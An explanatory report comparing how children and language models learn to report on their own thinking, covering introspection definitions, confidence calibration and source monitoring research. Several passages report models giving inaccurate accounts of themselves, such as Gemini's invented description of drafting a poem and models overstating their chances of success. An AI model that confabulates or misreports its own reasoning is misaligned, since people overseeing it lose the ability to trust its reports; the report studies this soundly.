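# Do Language Models Learn to Report on Their Own Thinking as Children Do?

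## What self-report, introspection and development mean here

A self-report is a statement that a person or machine makes about its own states, dispositions or reasoning, such as "I know that one", "I usually play safe" or "I counted on my fingers". Developmental psychologists study how children become able to make such statements truthfully. Children learn to judge how well they know something (metacognitive monitoring), to say whether they saw something, heard it from someone or imagined it (source monitoring), and to describe how they solved a problem. These abilities develop at different ages, and children make characteristic mistakes as they acquire them. Researchers now put similar questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models answer fluently, but fluent answers may be false.

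Suppose a teacher asks a seven-year-old and a language model to add 27 and 38. Both answer 65. When the teacher asks how they did it, both say they added 7 and 8, wrote down the 5 and carried the 1. The child may have done that, or may have rounded 27 up to 30, added 38, subtracted 3, and then given the explanation teachers like to hear. The model may have mentioned carrying because many textbooks explain such sums that way. The correct answer doesn't show how either of them reached it. When should the teacher believe their explanations, and do the child's become more trustworthy with age, or the model's with training?

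### Accurate, grounded, faithful

A self-report is accurate if it matches the state or process it describes, however the speaker arrived at it. It is grounded if that state or process caused it. For example, if a child's report of how she solved a sum is grounded, she would have given a different report had she used a different method. Introspection, as defined in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026), requires both accuracy and grounding.

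A self-report can easily be accurate without being based on introspection. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" (a transformer is the standard design for such networks). The description is true, but the model produces it because its developers trained it to, without inspecting its own architecture. People can do this too. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, imagine someone who has read that people judge how common a thing is by how easily examples come to mind, and who correctly guesses from that reading that they are doing so now.

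A report can also be grounded but inaccurate. For example, a child might say "I'm certain" about spellings she knows and "I'm nearly certain" about spellings she doesn't. Her words depend on what she knows, but she overstates her knowledge every time.

The obvious test for grounding is to change the state and see whether the report changes with it, but a report can pass this test without depending on the state. Morris and Plunkett call this causal bypassing. If researchers train a model to take risks and it then describes itself as a risk-taker, the training could have produced the habit and the description separately. This problem could affect most experiments in which researchers alter a model and then question it.

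"Faithful" has two uses in this literature. Atkinson and colleagues use it to mean accuracy in the sense used above. More often it describes explanations and written reasoning that reflect what actually determined the answer. If the child copied 65 from a neighbour and then wrote out a carrying calculation, the explanation would be unfaithful even if every line of the arithmetic were right.

Confabulation is a sincere but invented account of one's own states or reasons. Many experiments show that adults confabulate too, so growing up does not eliminate it. For a model, "sincere" can mean little more than that there is no evidence of an intent to mislead.

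Privileged access is information about oneself that an equally informed outsider does not have. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, use hunger as an example. You know that you are hungry without watching yourself, while everyone else has to go by your face, your words or a measurement. For a model, they require that an observer who sees only the input and output text cannot reliably recover the fact, and that the model can because its internal activity encodes it. Grounding is a weaker requirement. A person who works out from his shaking hands that he is nervous gives a grounded report, even though anyone else in the room could have given it.

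### A poem and a temperature setting

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) count a model's self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They call this definition lightweight because it does not require the model to have any direct or private view of itself.

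In the first example, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was asked for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The model wrote six lines in rhyming couplets, then listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision. It claimed to have jotted down phrases and "read the poem aloud several times", but it had no voice, and this version did not draft anything before replying. In another sample, the account describes replacing "grand" with "massive", but "grand" is still in the poem's first line.

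Comșa and Shanahan allow a charitable reading of some steps. Something inside the network presumably did represent the features of elephants, and the rhyme in the opening lines did influence later rhymes. They still reject the example because it has a much simpler explanation: the model imitated the many writers in its training text who describe how they write. By the definitions above, the report is inaccurate in places and, as far as anyone can tell, ungrounded throughout.

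The second example is temperature, a setting with no counterpart in human life, so there are no human confessions about it to copy. A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. It computes a score *z*ᵢ for each candidate token *i* and picks the token with a probability proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. If two words score 2 and 1, the model is about seven times as likely to pick the higher-scoring word at a temperature of 0.5, but only about twice as likely at 1.5. The text therefore becomes less predictable and odder as the temperature rises. The user or developer sets the temperature for each conversation, and the model cannot observe it directly.

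When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro for its temperature, it usually answered that it didn't have one, and sometimes answered about body heat instead. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and to judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, described the sentence as simple and factual, and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote of "relentless hordes" stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents", described the imagery as unconventional, and answered HIGH. Their appendix also includes two high-temperature replies that wrongly end in LOW. Still, the temperature setting clearly shaped the sentence, which in turn shaped the answer, and Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection.

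Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a report can be accurate and caused by the state it describes without being introspective. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. If he then correctly says that he has a fever, his report is accurate and his body caused the reading, but nobody would call it introspection. They propose a stricter standard, under which the process that produces the report must be more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

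They also reran the experiment on four newer models, at temperatures from 0 to 2, and varied the request. Each prompt asked for a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and either specified a factual or crazy sentence or left that open. Every model nearly always answered HIGH after a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one, more or less regardless of the actual temperature. In a second study, each model judged its own temperature no better than a different model did from the same prompt and sentence, and neither did better than chance.

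The chance-level scores weaken the original case more than the thermometer does, since a report that is right half the time on a two-way question isn't accurate. But Comșa and Shanahan picked Gemini 1.0 Pro because its writing varied more with temperature than its successor's did. If the newer models write much the same sentence at every setting, the sentence gives little evidence of the temperature to any reader, including the model that wrote it. The successful Gemini replies were probably accurate and grounded, by way of the visible text, and involved no privileged access.

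Lindsey's criteria would exclude them as well, because they require the internal state to influence the report inside the model, not through words the model has already produced. Zakharova (2025), in *Missing the Subject*, argues that a related lightweight account is too permissive because it requires only that a system represent its own mental states and be able to use those representations to guide what it does. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as introspection. It matters less if one asks separately whether a report is accurate, whether it is grounded, and whether an outsider could have done as well.

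### How a language model comes to be

A language model is a neural network, made of simple computing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters each time the network predicts the next token badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, says this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. It produces a base model, which continues whatever text it gets. If someone asks it how it did a sum, it may well continue with another worksheet exercise instead of an explanation.

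Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant that answers users. Developers train the model further on examples of good replies (supervised fine-tuning), then reward it for outputs that people prefer or that a program can confirm as correct, such as solutions in mathematics (reinforcement learning). The assistant that speaks as "I" takes shape largely at this stage, and many of its stock phrases about itself probably do too.

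The larger version of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, has 32 billion parameters. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that building its base model took about 47 days and post-training took about nine more. They also released checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at particular moments in its training. In this report, "scale" means the number of parameters together with the amount of computation used in training.

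Many recent models write out reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answers "sugar cube" and then gives three reasons. A reasoning model first tests a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the lines of the riddle, then answers "coffee bean". The reasons for the sugar cube come after the answer, so they cannot have produced it. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it, because the model takes in its own earlier text as it writes. The question of faithfulness is whether the chain of thought did influence the answer, and whether it mentions everything else that did.

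### Three things "develop" can mean

People who write about the development of language models may be comparing large models with small ones, late checkpoints of one model with early ones, or newer models with older ones.

A comparison by size uses models that have already finished training. *CogLM* (2024), for example, tests models with tasks based on Jean Piaget's theory of how children's thinking develops, and presents the result as a way to track the development of cognitive abilities. It mentions among its limitations that it did not look at different stages of training. The smaller models in such a study do not develop into the larger ones, so comparing them is like comparing adults with different natural abilities.

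Comparing generations of models combines the effects of several changes. A new model usually differs from the old one in its data and post-training, and often in size, and the company may publish little about any of these. A newer model is also not simply a larger one, since recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Lindsey, who studied several generations of Claude, partly addressed this problem by also testing unreleased variants that share the public version's pretrained model and differ only in post-training.

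Only the comparison of checkpoints follows a single model through time, as a psychologist might follow a child by visiting every few months. This requires developers to save and release intermediate copies of the model. *Pythia* (2023) introduced a suite of models for studying both training and scale. *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) describes the suite as ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with 144 checkpoints from the course of training. That study examined eight of the sizes at 18 points in training each, so model size and amount of training can be compared separately. Post-training can be followed in the same way when developers release a copy after each stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) does this for three open base models, including Olmo 3.

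Such studies are still rare. *The potential -- and the pitfalls -- of using pre-trained language models* (2025) recommends testing models at regular intervals during pretraining and notes that work comparing models with human cognition often doesn't do this. Much of the evidence on self-report therefore compares models of different sizes or generations, and is relevant to development only by analogy.

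### What "as children do" would require

Psychologists have asked a similar question about children with intellectual disabilities. *How do Children with Intellectual Disabilities Empathize* summarises Edward Zigler's two answers. The developmental hypothesis is that these children pass through the same stages as other children, only more slowly, and think with the same cognitive structures. The difference hypothesis is that the sequence, the structures or the reasoning differ. Both can predict the same low score on a given day, so a score alone cannot decide between them. The claim that models learn to report on themselves as children do combines three claims: that the abilities appear in the same order, that the typical errors are the same, and that improvement has the same causes.

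The order in which skills appear is the easiest part of development to check. *Scaling of Early Social Cognitive Skills in Typically Developing Infants and Children* uses a Guttman scale to test whether autistic children acquire social skills in the usual order. Such a scale ranks tasks so that a child who passes a harder one has normally passed all the easier ones. In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) applied the idea to models, but they studied grammar, not self-report. They trained 48 copies of GPT-2, an early language model, from different random starting points and tested them every 100 training steps. Children master simple sentences first, then questions, then relative clauses ("the boy that I saw sang"). On matching tests, 46 of the 48 models followed the same order.

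This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Evanson and colleagues calculate the probability of it arising by chance as (1/6)^46, which assumes that each model's learning order is independent. But the models share a design and a training text, and they tend to learn skills in the same order as one another, so their match with children is closer to a single result with a one-in-six chance of occurring. A claim about self-report based on two or three abilities would have the same weakness.

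Errors are more informative than overall accuracy, because there are many ways of being wrong. When Evanson and colleagues looked only at sentences in which a nearby noun suggests the wrong form of the verb, their models did no better than chance on relative clauses, because they had been relying on a shortcut. We can likewise look at which wrong answers appear in self-reports. A child who counted on her fingers might say "I just knew it" or recite the carrying method, and these are different mistakes. A model that matched children's overall accuracy but made neither mistake would not be much like them.

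Causes are the hardest of the three to establish. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that a model's learning curve may resemble a child's without any shared mechanism of change. In their view, evidence for a shared mechanism would come from altering the training content, its order or the network's design, and seeing whether development changes as the theory predicts. A child's account of how she did the sum might improve because she has become better at noticing her own steps, has learned the words for them, or has found out which account wins approval. A model's account might improve only because its training text contained more worked examples. Researchers could test this by training a second copy without those examples. They can't do the same with a child, so in this one respect the model is easier to study.

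## Knowing whether you know the answer

The teacher could also ask the child and the model how sure they are that 65 is right. Answering well takes metacognitive monitoring, which psychologists measure by asking people to rate their confidence in each test answer and comparing the ratings with the marks.

Someone is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers they give with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. Someone discriminates well if they are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Suppose Anna and Ben each take a ten-question test and get seven right. Anna says "70% sure" every time. Her calibration is perfect, but her ratings don't help anyone find her three mistakes. Ben says "100%" for each of his seven right answers and "90%" for each of his three wrong ones. He is badly overconfident, since his average confidence is 97% and his score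 is 70%. But his discrimination is perfect, so a teacher who knew his habits could pick out every mistake. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) makes the same point with ratings of 100% and 99%.

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence ratings. It is 0 for Anna and 27 percentage points for Ben. AUROC, a common measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Anna scores 0.5, which is no better than chance, and Ben scores 1.

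People who know a subject better also have more information to use when they rate their confidence, so a difference in discrimination may only reflect a difference in knowledge. A measure called meta-d′ addresses this. In a task with two possible answers, d′ measures how well someone performs, and meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the same confidence ratings. If meta-d′ divided by d′ is 1, the ratings use all the available information. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, points out that the ratio makes no sense for open-ended questions, so much of the research on models has to use other measures.

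### Children's confidence in their mistakes

Three-year-olds can, to some extent, tell their right answers from their wrong ones if the task is simple and the confidence scale has only two options, according to the studies reviewed by Bayard, van Loon and colleagues (2021) in *Developmental Improvements and Persisting Difficulties in Children’s Metacognitive Monitoring and Control Skills*. Preschoolers also ask for help when they are uncertain and study difficult items for longer than easy ones. By the age of five or six, children give stronger memories higher confidence ratings, as Souchay, Guillery-Girard and colleagues (2013) report in *Subjective Experience of Episodic Memory and Metacognition*.

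Children's confidence ratings are still much too high, especially for wrong answers. At the University of Bern, Bayard and colleagues tested 305 children aged about seven and a half or nine and a half, and tested most of them again a year later. The children studied 12 or 16 Japanese characters, each paired with a picture. They used a seven-point "thermometer" to rate how sure they were that they would find the right picture later, then chose from four pictures and rated how sure they were of their choice. Finally, they could keep or withdraw each answer. They earned one point for each right answer they kept and lost three for each wrong one.

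Children rated right answers an average of 1.3 points higher than wrong ones when they gave the ratings after choosing, but only 0.8 points higher when they gave them before the test. The ratings given after choosing also improved more over the year. A comparison with children who took the test only once suggests that this was mostly natural development, not practice. In one analysis of the second test, wrong answers still averaged about 4.5 on the thermometer, compared with 5.3 for right ones. The younger group withdrew about half of its wrong answers on the first test and 70% on the second, while the older group withdrew 67% and then 78%.

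Most of the improvement at this age comes from children becoming less confident in their wrong answers, according to research that Steiner, van Loon and colleagues (2019) summarise in *Development of Children’s monitoring and control when learning from texts*. Younger children tend to judge their answers by how hard they tried or how much they want to be right, while older children pay more attention to how easily the answer came to mind, which is usually a better guide.

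Ease can also mislead children about what they know. Rohwer, Kloo and Perner (2012), in *Escape From Metaignorance*, hid a toy in a box and asked children aged three to seven whether they knew which toy it was. When the children had seen no toys beforehand, the three-year-olds correctly said they didn't know 97% of the time. When they had seen two toys and the experimenter used a screen to hide which one went into the box, they said so only 22% of the time. In the same condition, five-year-olds said they didn't know 35% of the time and six-year-olds 93%. Of the 45 children under six who claimed to know, only 5 withdrew the claim when the experimenter asked whether they really knew or were just guessing.

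In a second experiment, the children saw 2, 3, 5 or 10 toys before the experimenter hid one, so the chance of a wrong guess ranged from 50% to 90%. The number of toys made no significant difference. Rohwer and colleagues conclude that young children claim to know when a plausible answer comes to mind easily, and ignore how many other answers are possible. Misunderstanding the word "know" probably doesn't fully explain this. Rohwer and colleagues cite a study by Pillow in which five-year-olds used a nonverbal scale and still rated themselves about 80% certain of the colour of a hidden ball.

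Older children and adults make a similar mistake about explanations. Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices, and the ratings dropped after people tried to explain how the devices worked. Mills and Keil found that children also overrate their understanding of devices until they try to explain them. Adults make this mistake much less with facts and not at all with procedures, so someone who monitors one kind of knowledge well may monitor another badly.

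### What this predicts for models

If models developed as children do, they would be able to tell right answers from wrong ones before they were well calibrated. They would show doubt in their behaviour before they expressed it in words, and high confidence in wrong answers would be the last fault to disappear. The prediction about behaviour is the least certain, because children seem to feel no doubt in the hidden-toy task.

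Researchers can measure a model's confidence in more ways than a child's. They can read the probability that the model assigns to its answer, or ask the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or let it decline to answer and see whether it does. Only the stated percentage is a self-report, and the measures often give different results.

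Modern work on this question began with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities to the options, and calibration improved with size. The models also answered open questions and then judged whether their own answers were true. These judgements were poorly calibrated unless the prompt included worked examples. The examples improved calibration more than discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which suggests that the models already had much of that ability.

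Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from a question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. After training only on trivia, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.93 on arithmetic problems, though its predictions there were poorly calibrated. On a story-completion task, it reached only 0.61. Both experiments fit the pattern seen in children, since the models were better at discrimination than at calibration.

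One of the models' errors is also a little like the error of the children who saw two toys and claimed to know which one was in the box. When the researchers replaced the last option in a multiple-choice question with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. Unlike the model, though, the children could have said that they didn't know.

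### Calibrated first, overconfident later

More recent work suggests that a model's size matters less than Kadavath and colleagues' results imply, and that its training matters more. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers amount to "Paris", the confidence is 70%. They tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones. Kadavath and colleagues' smaller models may have done worse partly because they had to answer using lettered options.

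Pretraining can produce this calibration without anyone aiming for it. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a large set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. It would predict its training text better if it lowered its confidence on such questions, so training pushes it to do so. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this works as long as the model can predict which answer it is likely to give. It usually can't do this for long mathematical problems, and base models that wrote out their reasoning on such problems were poorly calibrated.

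Reinforcement learning doesn't push towards calibration in this way. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a seven-billion-parameter model: the base model, a version fine-tuned on good replies, and a version trained further on preferences between replies. Only the last was badly miscalibrated. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The model's accuracy also improved, but it became overconfident even when it was wrong.

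So models start out well calibrated and then become overconfident, whereas children start out overconfident and slowly become better calibrated, and the first part of the prediction fails here. However, a base model's calibration is in the spread of its answers, which the model may be unable to report. The developmental finding concerns what children say about their answers, so the better comparison is with what models say about theirs.

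Post-training also seems to distort the level of a model's confidence more than how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired the calibration of a post-trained model by setting its temperature to 2.5, which evens out the probabilities but adds no information about which answers are right. When Cacioli used answer probabilities to separate right from wrong answers to trivia questions, the base version of Llama 3 8B had an AUROC of 0.85 and the post-trained version 0.83, though this is only one pair of models. Of the four models in the study, the one with the most accurate answers had the least informative confidence, so more knowledge doesn't automatically bring better monitoring.

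Scoring may explain some of the overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. A pupil who had spent years on tests like that might also sound overconfident. The Bern children, by contrast, lost three points for every wrong answer they kept. The researchers chose that penalty because earlier studies had shown that children of this age need clear scoring before they will act on their doubts.

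### What models say about their confidence

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from three families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most discriminated better than chance between tasks they would solve and tasks they would fail. These models were therefore more like Ben than Anna, and more like young schoolchildren than base models are. Larger and newer models were generally no better, except in the Claude family, where more capable models were less overconfident and appeared to discriminate better.

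Other results give size a larger role. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a study by Wen and colleagues in which smaller models were overconfident on all tasks, while larger ones were underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones, as people tend to be. Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5 and two other recent models on simple two-way judgements, such as whether a sentence came from speech or writing. On every task, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ was above 0.5 but clearly below 1, so the models' confidence ratings reflected much, but not all, of the available information.

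Stated confidence is also coarse. Cacioli cites a study in which more than 78% of a model's confidence ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), models gave right and wrong answers the same few confidence values even after being trained for calibration. Children also struggle to distinguish "very unsure" from "somewhat unsure" until the end of primary school, but the reason may be different. A model's training text includes many confident people using round numbers, and the model may simply imitate them.

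The model most resembles children in its confidence about wrong answers. Before calibration training, the model in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) was mostly confident when it was wrong. Training lowered its confidence in wrong answers and left its reasoning about as accurate as before. The analysis suggests that the model already had the relevant information internally and learned to put it into words. Falling confidence in wrong answers is also the main change in primary-school children. The model needed training aimed at this fault, but children may get some similar help, since Steiner and colleagues attribute their improvement to teachers' questions and feedback as well as brain maturation.

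Like the Bern children, models generally judge an answer better after working it out than before. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that ratings given after the solution were usually better on both calibration and discrimination, though the difference in calibration was smallest for factual recall. The improvement was less consistent on long tasks. When Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for repeated estimates during programming jobs with many steps, only four discriminated significantly better at the end than at the start, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. People, by contrast, tend to become less sure of themselves when they try to explain how a device works.

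### Acting on doubt

A model that says it is 95% sure of an answer might still decline the question if allowed to. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded their confidence. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, not to answer. The models tended to decline where their confidence had been low, and confidence had about ten times as much effect on these decisions as the other factors the researchers tested.

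To test whether confidence affects a model's decision to decline a question, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the average difference between its activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. Adding this difference to the model's activity boosted its confidence and made it decline less often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the decision to decline is grounded. Stated confidence was worse than answer probabilities at separating right from wrong answers, but it helped to predict when a model would decline even after the researchers accounted for those probabilities. The percentage a model gives is therefore a poor summary of its confidence, though it does carry some information about it.

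*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) also compares what models say with what they do. Stated confidence, internal signals and a behavioural measure of consensus all had a calibration error of about four percentage points. But the behavioural measure was more than twice as good as stated confidence at separating questions the models were likely to answer correctly from those they were unlikely to. This fits the idea that behaviour carries more information about doubt than words do. It doesn't show that the behaviour came first, which researchers could test only by following one model through its training.

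Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, uses games inspired by research on animals instead of self-reports. In the Delegate Game, a model sees how well a teammate does on some sample questions. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming for the highest combined number of correct answers. A model that can sense which questions it will get wrong should pass on those. Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as a question's topic and length, so that a model would get no credit for spotting questions that look hard to everyone.

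Many of the 17 models showed some ability to pass on the right questions, and newer models were generally better, but the effects were small. The correlation between answering a question in the game and having got it right earlier never exceeded 0.3, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Where Ackerman could measure the uncertainty in a model's earlier answer probabilities, its correlation with the model's choice to answer or pass reached almost 0.5. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its teammate scored higher together than the stronger of the two would have alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the four question sets. Models also relied on poor cues. Several passed more often on questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Young children make a similar mistake when they judge an answer by how hard they tried.

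A model can become more cautious without getting better at telling which of its answers are wrong. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each of which paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. The model had an even chance of being able to complete each one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its failures and came to accept only about half the contracts, which raised its profits. Its stated chance of success fell much less, and it became no better at telling which contracts it could complete. As predicted, its behaviour changed before its stated confidence did, but it had mainly learned to take fewer risks.

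In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, the model sees a question from an earlier test and is told, truthfully or not, that its answer was wrong. It must then give a different answer without seeing the first one, which it can do reliably only by working out what it would have said. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 were the only models whose results on both question sets Ackerman could not explain by some other strategy, such as picking implausible options. But in the Delegate Game, OpenAI's models had a strong tendency to answer questions themselves, even when passing them on would have been wiser. Ackerman suspects that this habit came from post-training. If so, their reluctance to delegate is weak evidence about whether they can detect their own doubt.

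## Knowing where a belief or a sentence came from

A child can know that 27 and 38 make 65 and still be wrong about how she found out. A friend may have whispered the answer, and a week later she remembers working it out herself. Such mistakes matter because how much we should trust a belief depends on its source. Haigh and Robinson (2007) point out in *What Children Know About the Source of their Knowledge* that someone who thinks he saw an event he only heard about may trust his belief too much and pass on a rumour as fact.

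The most widely used account of how people judge sources, from Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay's *Source Monitoring* (1993), holds that memories carry no label such as "seen" or "dreamt", so people must infer the source from whatever comes to mind. Johnson and Mitchell, in an encyclopedia entry also called *Source Monitoring*, explain that memories of real events usually contain more sights, sounds, places and times, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the mental effort that produced them. For example, if you remember the taste of a pill, you probably took it, but if you only remember telling yourself to take it, you may not have.

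Most of these judgements are quick, but people sometimes reason more carefully. For example, you might clearly remember Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recall that Frank was out of town that night. People also go by plausibility. *Source memory for advertisements* describes someone who decides they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. This method can fail when a newspaper prints something out of character. Accurate and inaccurate judgements come from the same process, so the errors show which cues people use. People who hear "thread", "haystack" and "sharp" often remember hearing "needle" too, presumably because they thought of it at the time.

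That last mistake is a failure of reality monitoring, the ability to distinguish what came from the outside world from what came from one's own mind. Telling two outside sources apart, such as two teachers, is a different task. In *Monitoring what is real*, Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017) tested 45 adults using familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". Sometimes the second word was missing and participants had to supply it. Later, they were more likely to misremember a word they had supplied as one the experimenters had presented than the reverse. One explanation is that people expect to remember having thought of something, so when they don't, they conclude that it came from someone else.

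Children master some of these distinctions before others. Tang, Dickey and Samuelsen (2016), in *Young Children's Reports of When Events Occurred*, cite a study in which two-and-a-half-year-olds showed some ability to say whether they or the experimenter had put an item in a model farm. Children learn to tell real actions from imagined ones later, and on many tasks they perform as well as adults at about age ten.

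Younger children may also need help to compare sources. In *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring*, Earhart and Roberts (2014) had 263 children aged four to eight watch a science demonstration and listen to a story with similar content. Several days later, the children under seven were more accurate when the interviewer asked them to consider both sources together than when she asked about one at a time. The seven- and eight-year-olds did equally well either way.

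### Knowing what is in the tunnel but not how

Three-year-olds often can't say how they know something they learned a moment ago. *Does evidentiality support source monitoring and false belief understanding?* (Kandemirci, Theakston and colleagues, 2023) uses a task based on an influential 1988 experiment on this by Gopnik and Graf. The child finds out what is in a bag by looking inside, being told by the experimenter, or working it out from a clue. The experimenter then asks what is in the bag and how the child knows. In studies of this kind, three- and four-year-olds usually get the contents right but are much worse at saying how they know. They do better if the experimenter offers a choice of answers, such as "Did you see it, or did I tell you?"

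O'Neill and Gopnik (1991) hid an object in a tunnel and let preschoolers touch it, see it or hear what it was. According to Matsui and colleagues (2006), three-year-olds could identify the object but generally couldn't explain how they knew. Psychologists disagree about why. The children might not understand the question, might not remember what happened, or might not realise that you learn about something by looking at it.

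Three-year-olds often fail to show how they found something out even when they can answer without words, which suggests that wording is not the whole problem. O'Neill and Chong (2001), in *Preschool Children's Difficulty Understanding the Types of Information*, tested 20 three-year-olds and 20 four-year-olds on all five senses. In one task, a child sniffed a bottle, said that it was strawberry bubble bath, and then had to say how she had found out. Even when O'Neill and Chong gave credit for sniffing the bottle again, the three-year-olds were right only 47% of the time, compared with 82% for the four-year-olds. Six of the three-year-olds failed with every sense. Some children just repeated what they had found out.

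Perner and Ruffman favour an explanation based on memory, in which young children don't store the experience of looking or listening because they don't understand its connection with knowing. Haigh and Robinson tested this explanation. In earlier studies with a single source, a child could correctly answer "I saw it" without understanding that seeing it was why she knew, so they gave children two possible sources in every trial. For example, a child might look at a toy frog, which didn't reveal whether it was hard or soft, while the experimenter felt it and announced that it was hard.

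In their first experiment, with 37 children aged three and a half to five and a half, Haigh and Robinson found that the children were better at saying who had looked and who had felt than at saying how they knew. In the second, 30 children correctly explained how they knew in an average of 1.6 out of four trials, but in an average of 3.1 they remembered both which player had been right and what the better-informed player's words were. So they often remembered the experimenter's words but didn't identify them as the reason they knew. This is strong evidence against the memory explanation, at least over a delay of a few seconds. Children also found "because you told me" harder than "because I saw it" or "because I felt it", which suggests that many of them understood the question.

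The third experiment, with 59 children, tested whether children who can't name the source of a belief still take it into account. After a child had accepted the experimenter's word about a toy, either the experimenter said he wasn't sure he had looked or felt properly, or a puppet said it wasn't sure which toy was inside. The experimenter's doubt should matter more, because the child's belief depended on what the experimenter had seen or felt. After the puppet's doubt, children insisted an average of 1.27 times over two trials that it couldn't be the other toy, compared with 0.45 times after the experimenter's doubt.

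Children who had failed to say how they knew showed this difference as clearly as those who had succeeded. The groups were too small to rule out a modest gap between them, but the result suggests that children act on the source of a belief before they can report it.

### "I've always known that"

Children also make mistakes about when they learned something. Taylor, Esbensen and Bennett (1994) taught four- and five-year-olds new facts, for example that a tiger's stripes help to camouflage it, and immediately asked how long they had known them. Most said they had known for a long time, and tended to think other children would know too. When Taylor and colleagues gave children stickers, 90% correctly said they had just received them. Five-year-olds could also tell that they hadn't known new colour words before, while four-year-olds did better if the experimenter explicitly taught the word.

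Sutherland and Cimpian taught children aged four to seven either a general fact, that opossums make their homes in foliage, or a specific one, that "this opossum" does. According to the University of Illinois, the children more often felt that they had already known the general fact. Older children were better overall at recognising new knowledge, but the gap between general and specific facts was no smaller. Adults also mistake new facts for ones they already knew. In *The Illusory-Knowledge Effect* (Begg, Robertson and colleagues, 1996), people studied facts and then took a quiz. They were told to write only the answers they would have known without studying, but they wrote about 20% too many.

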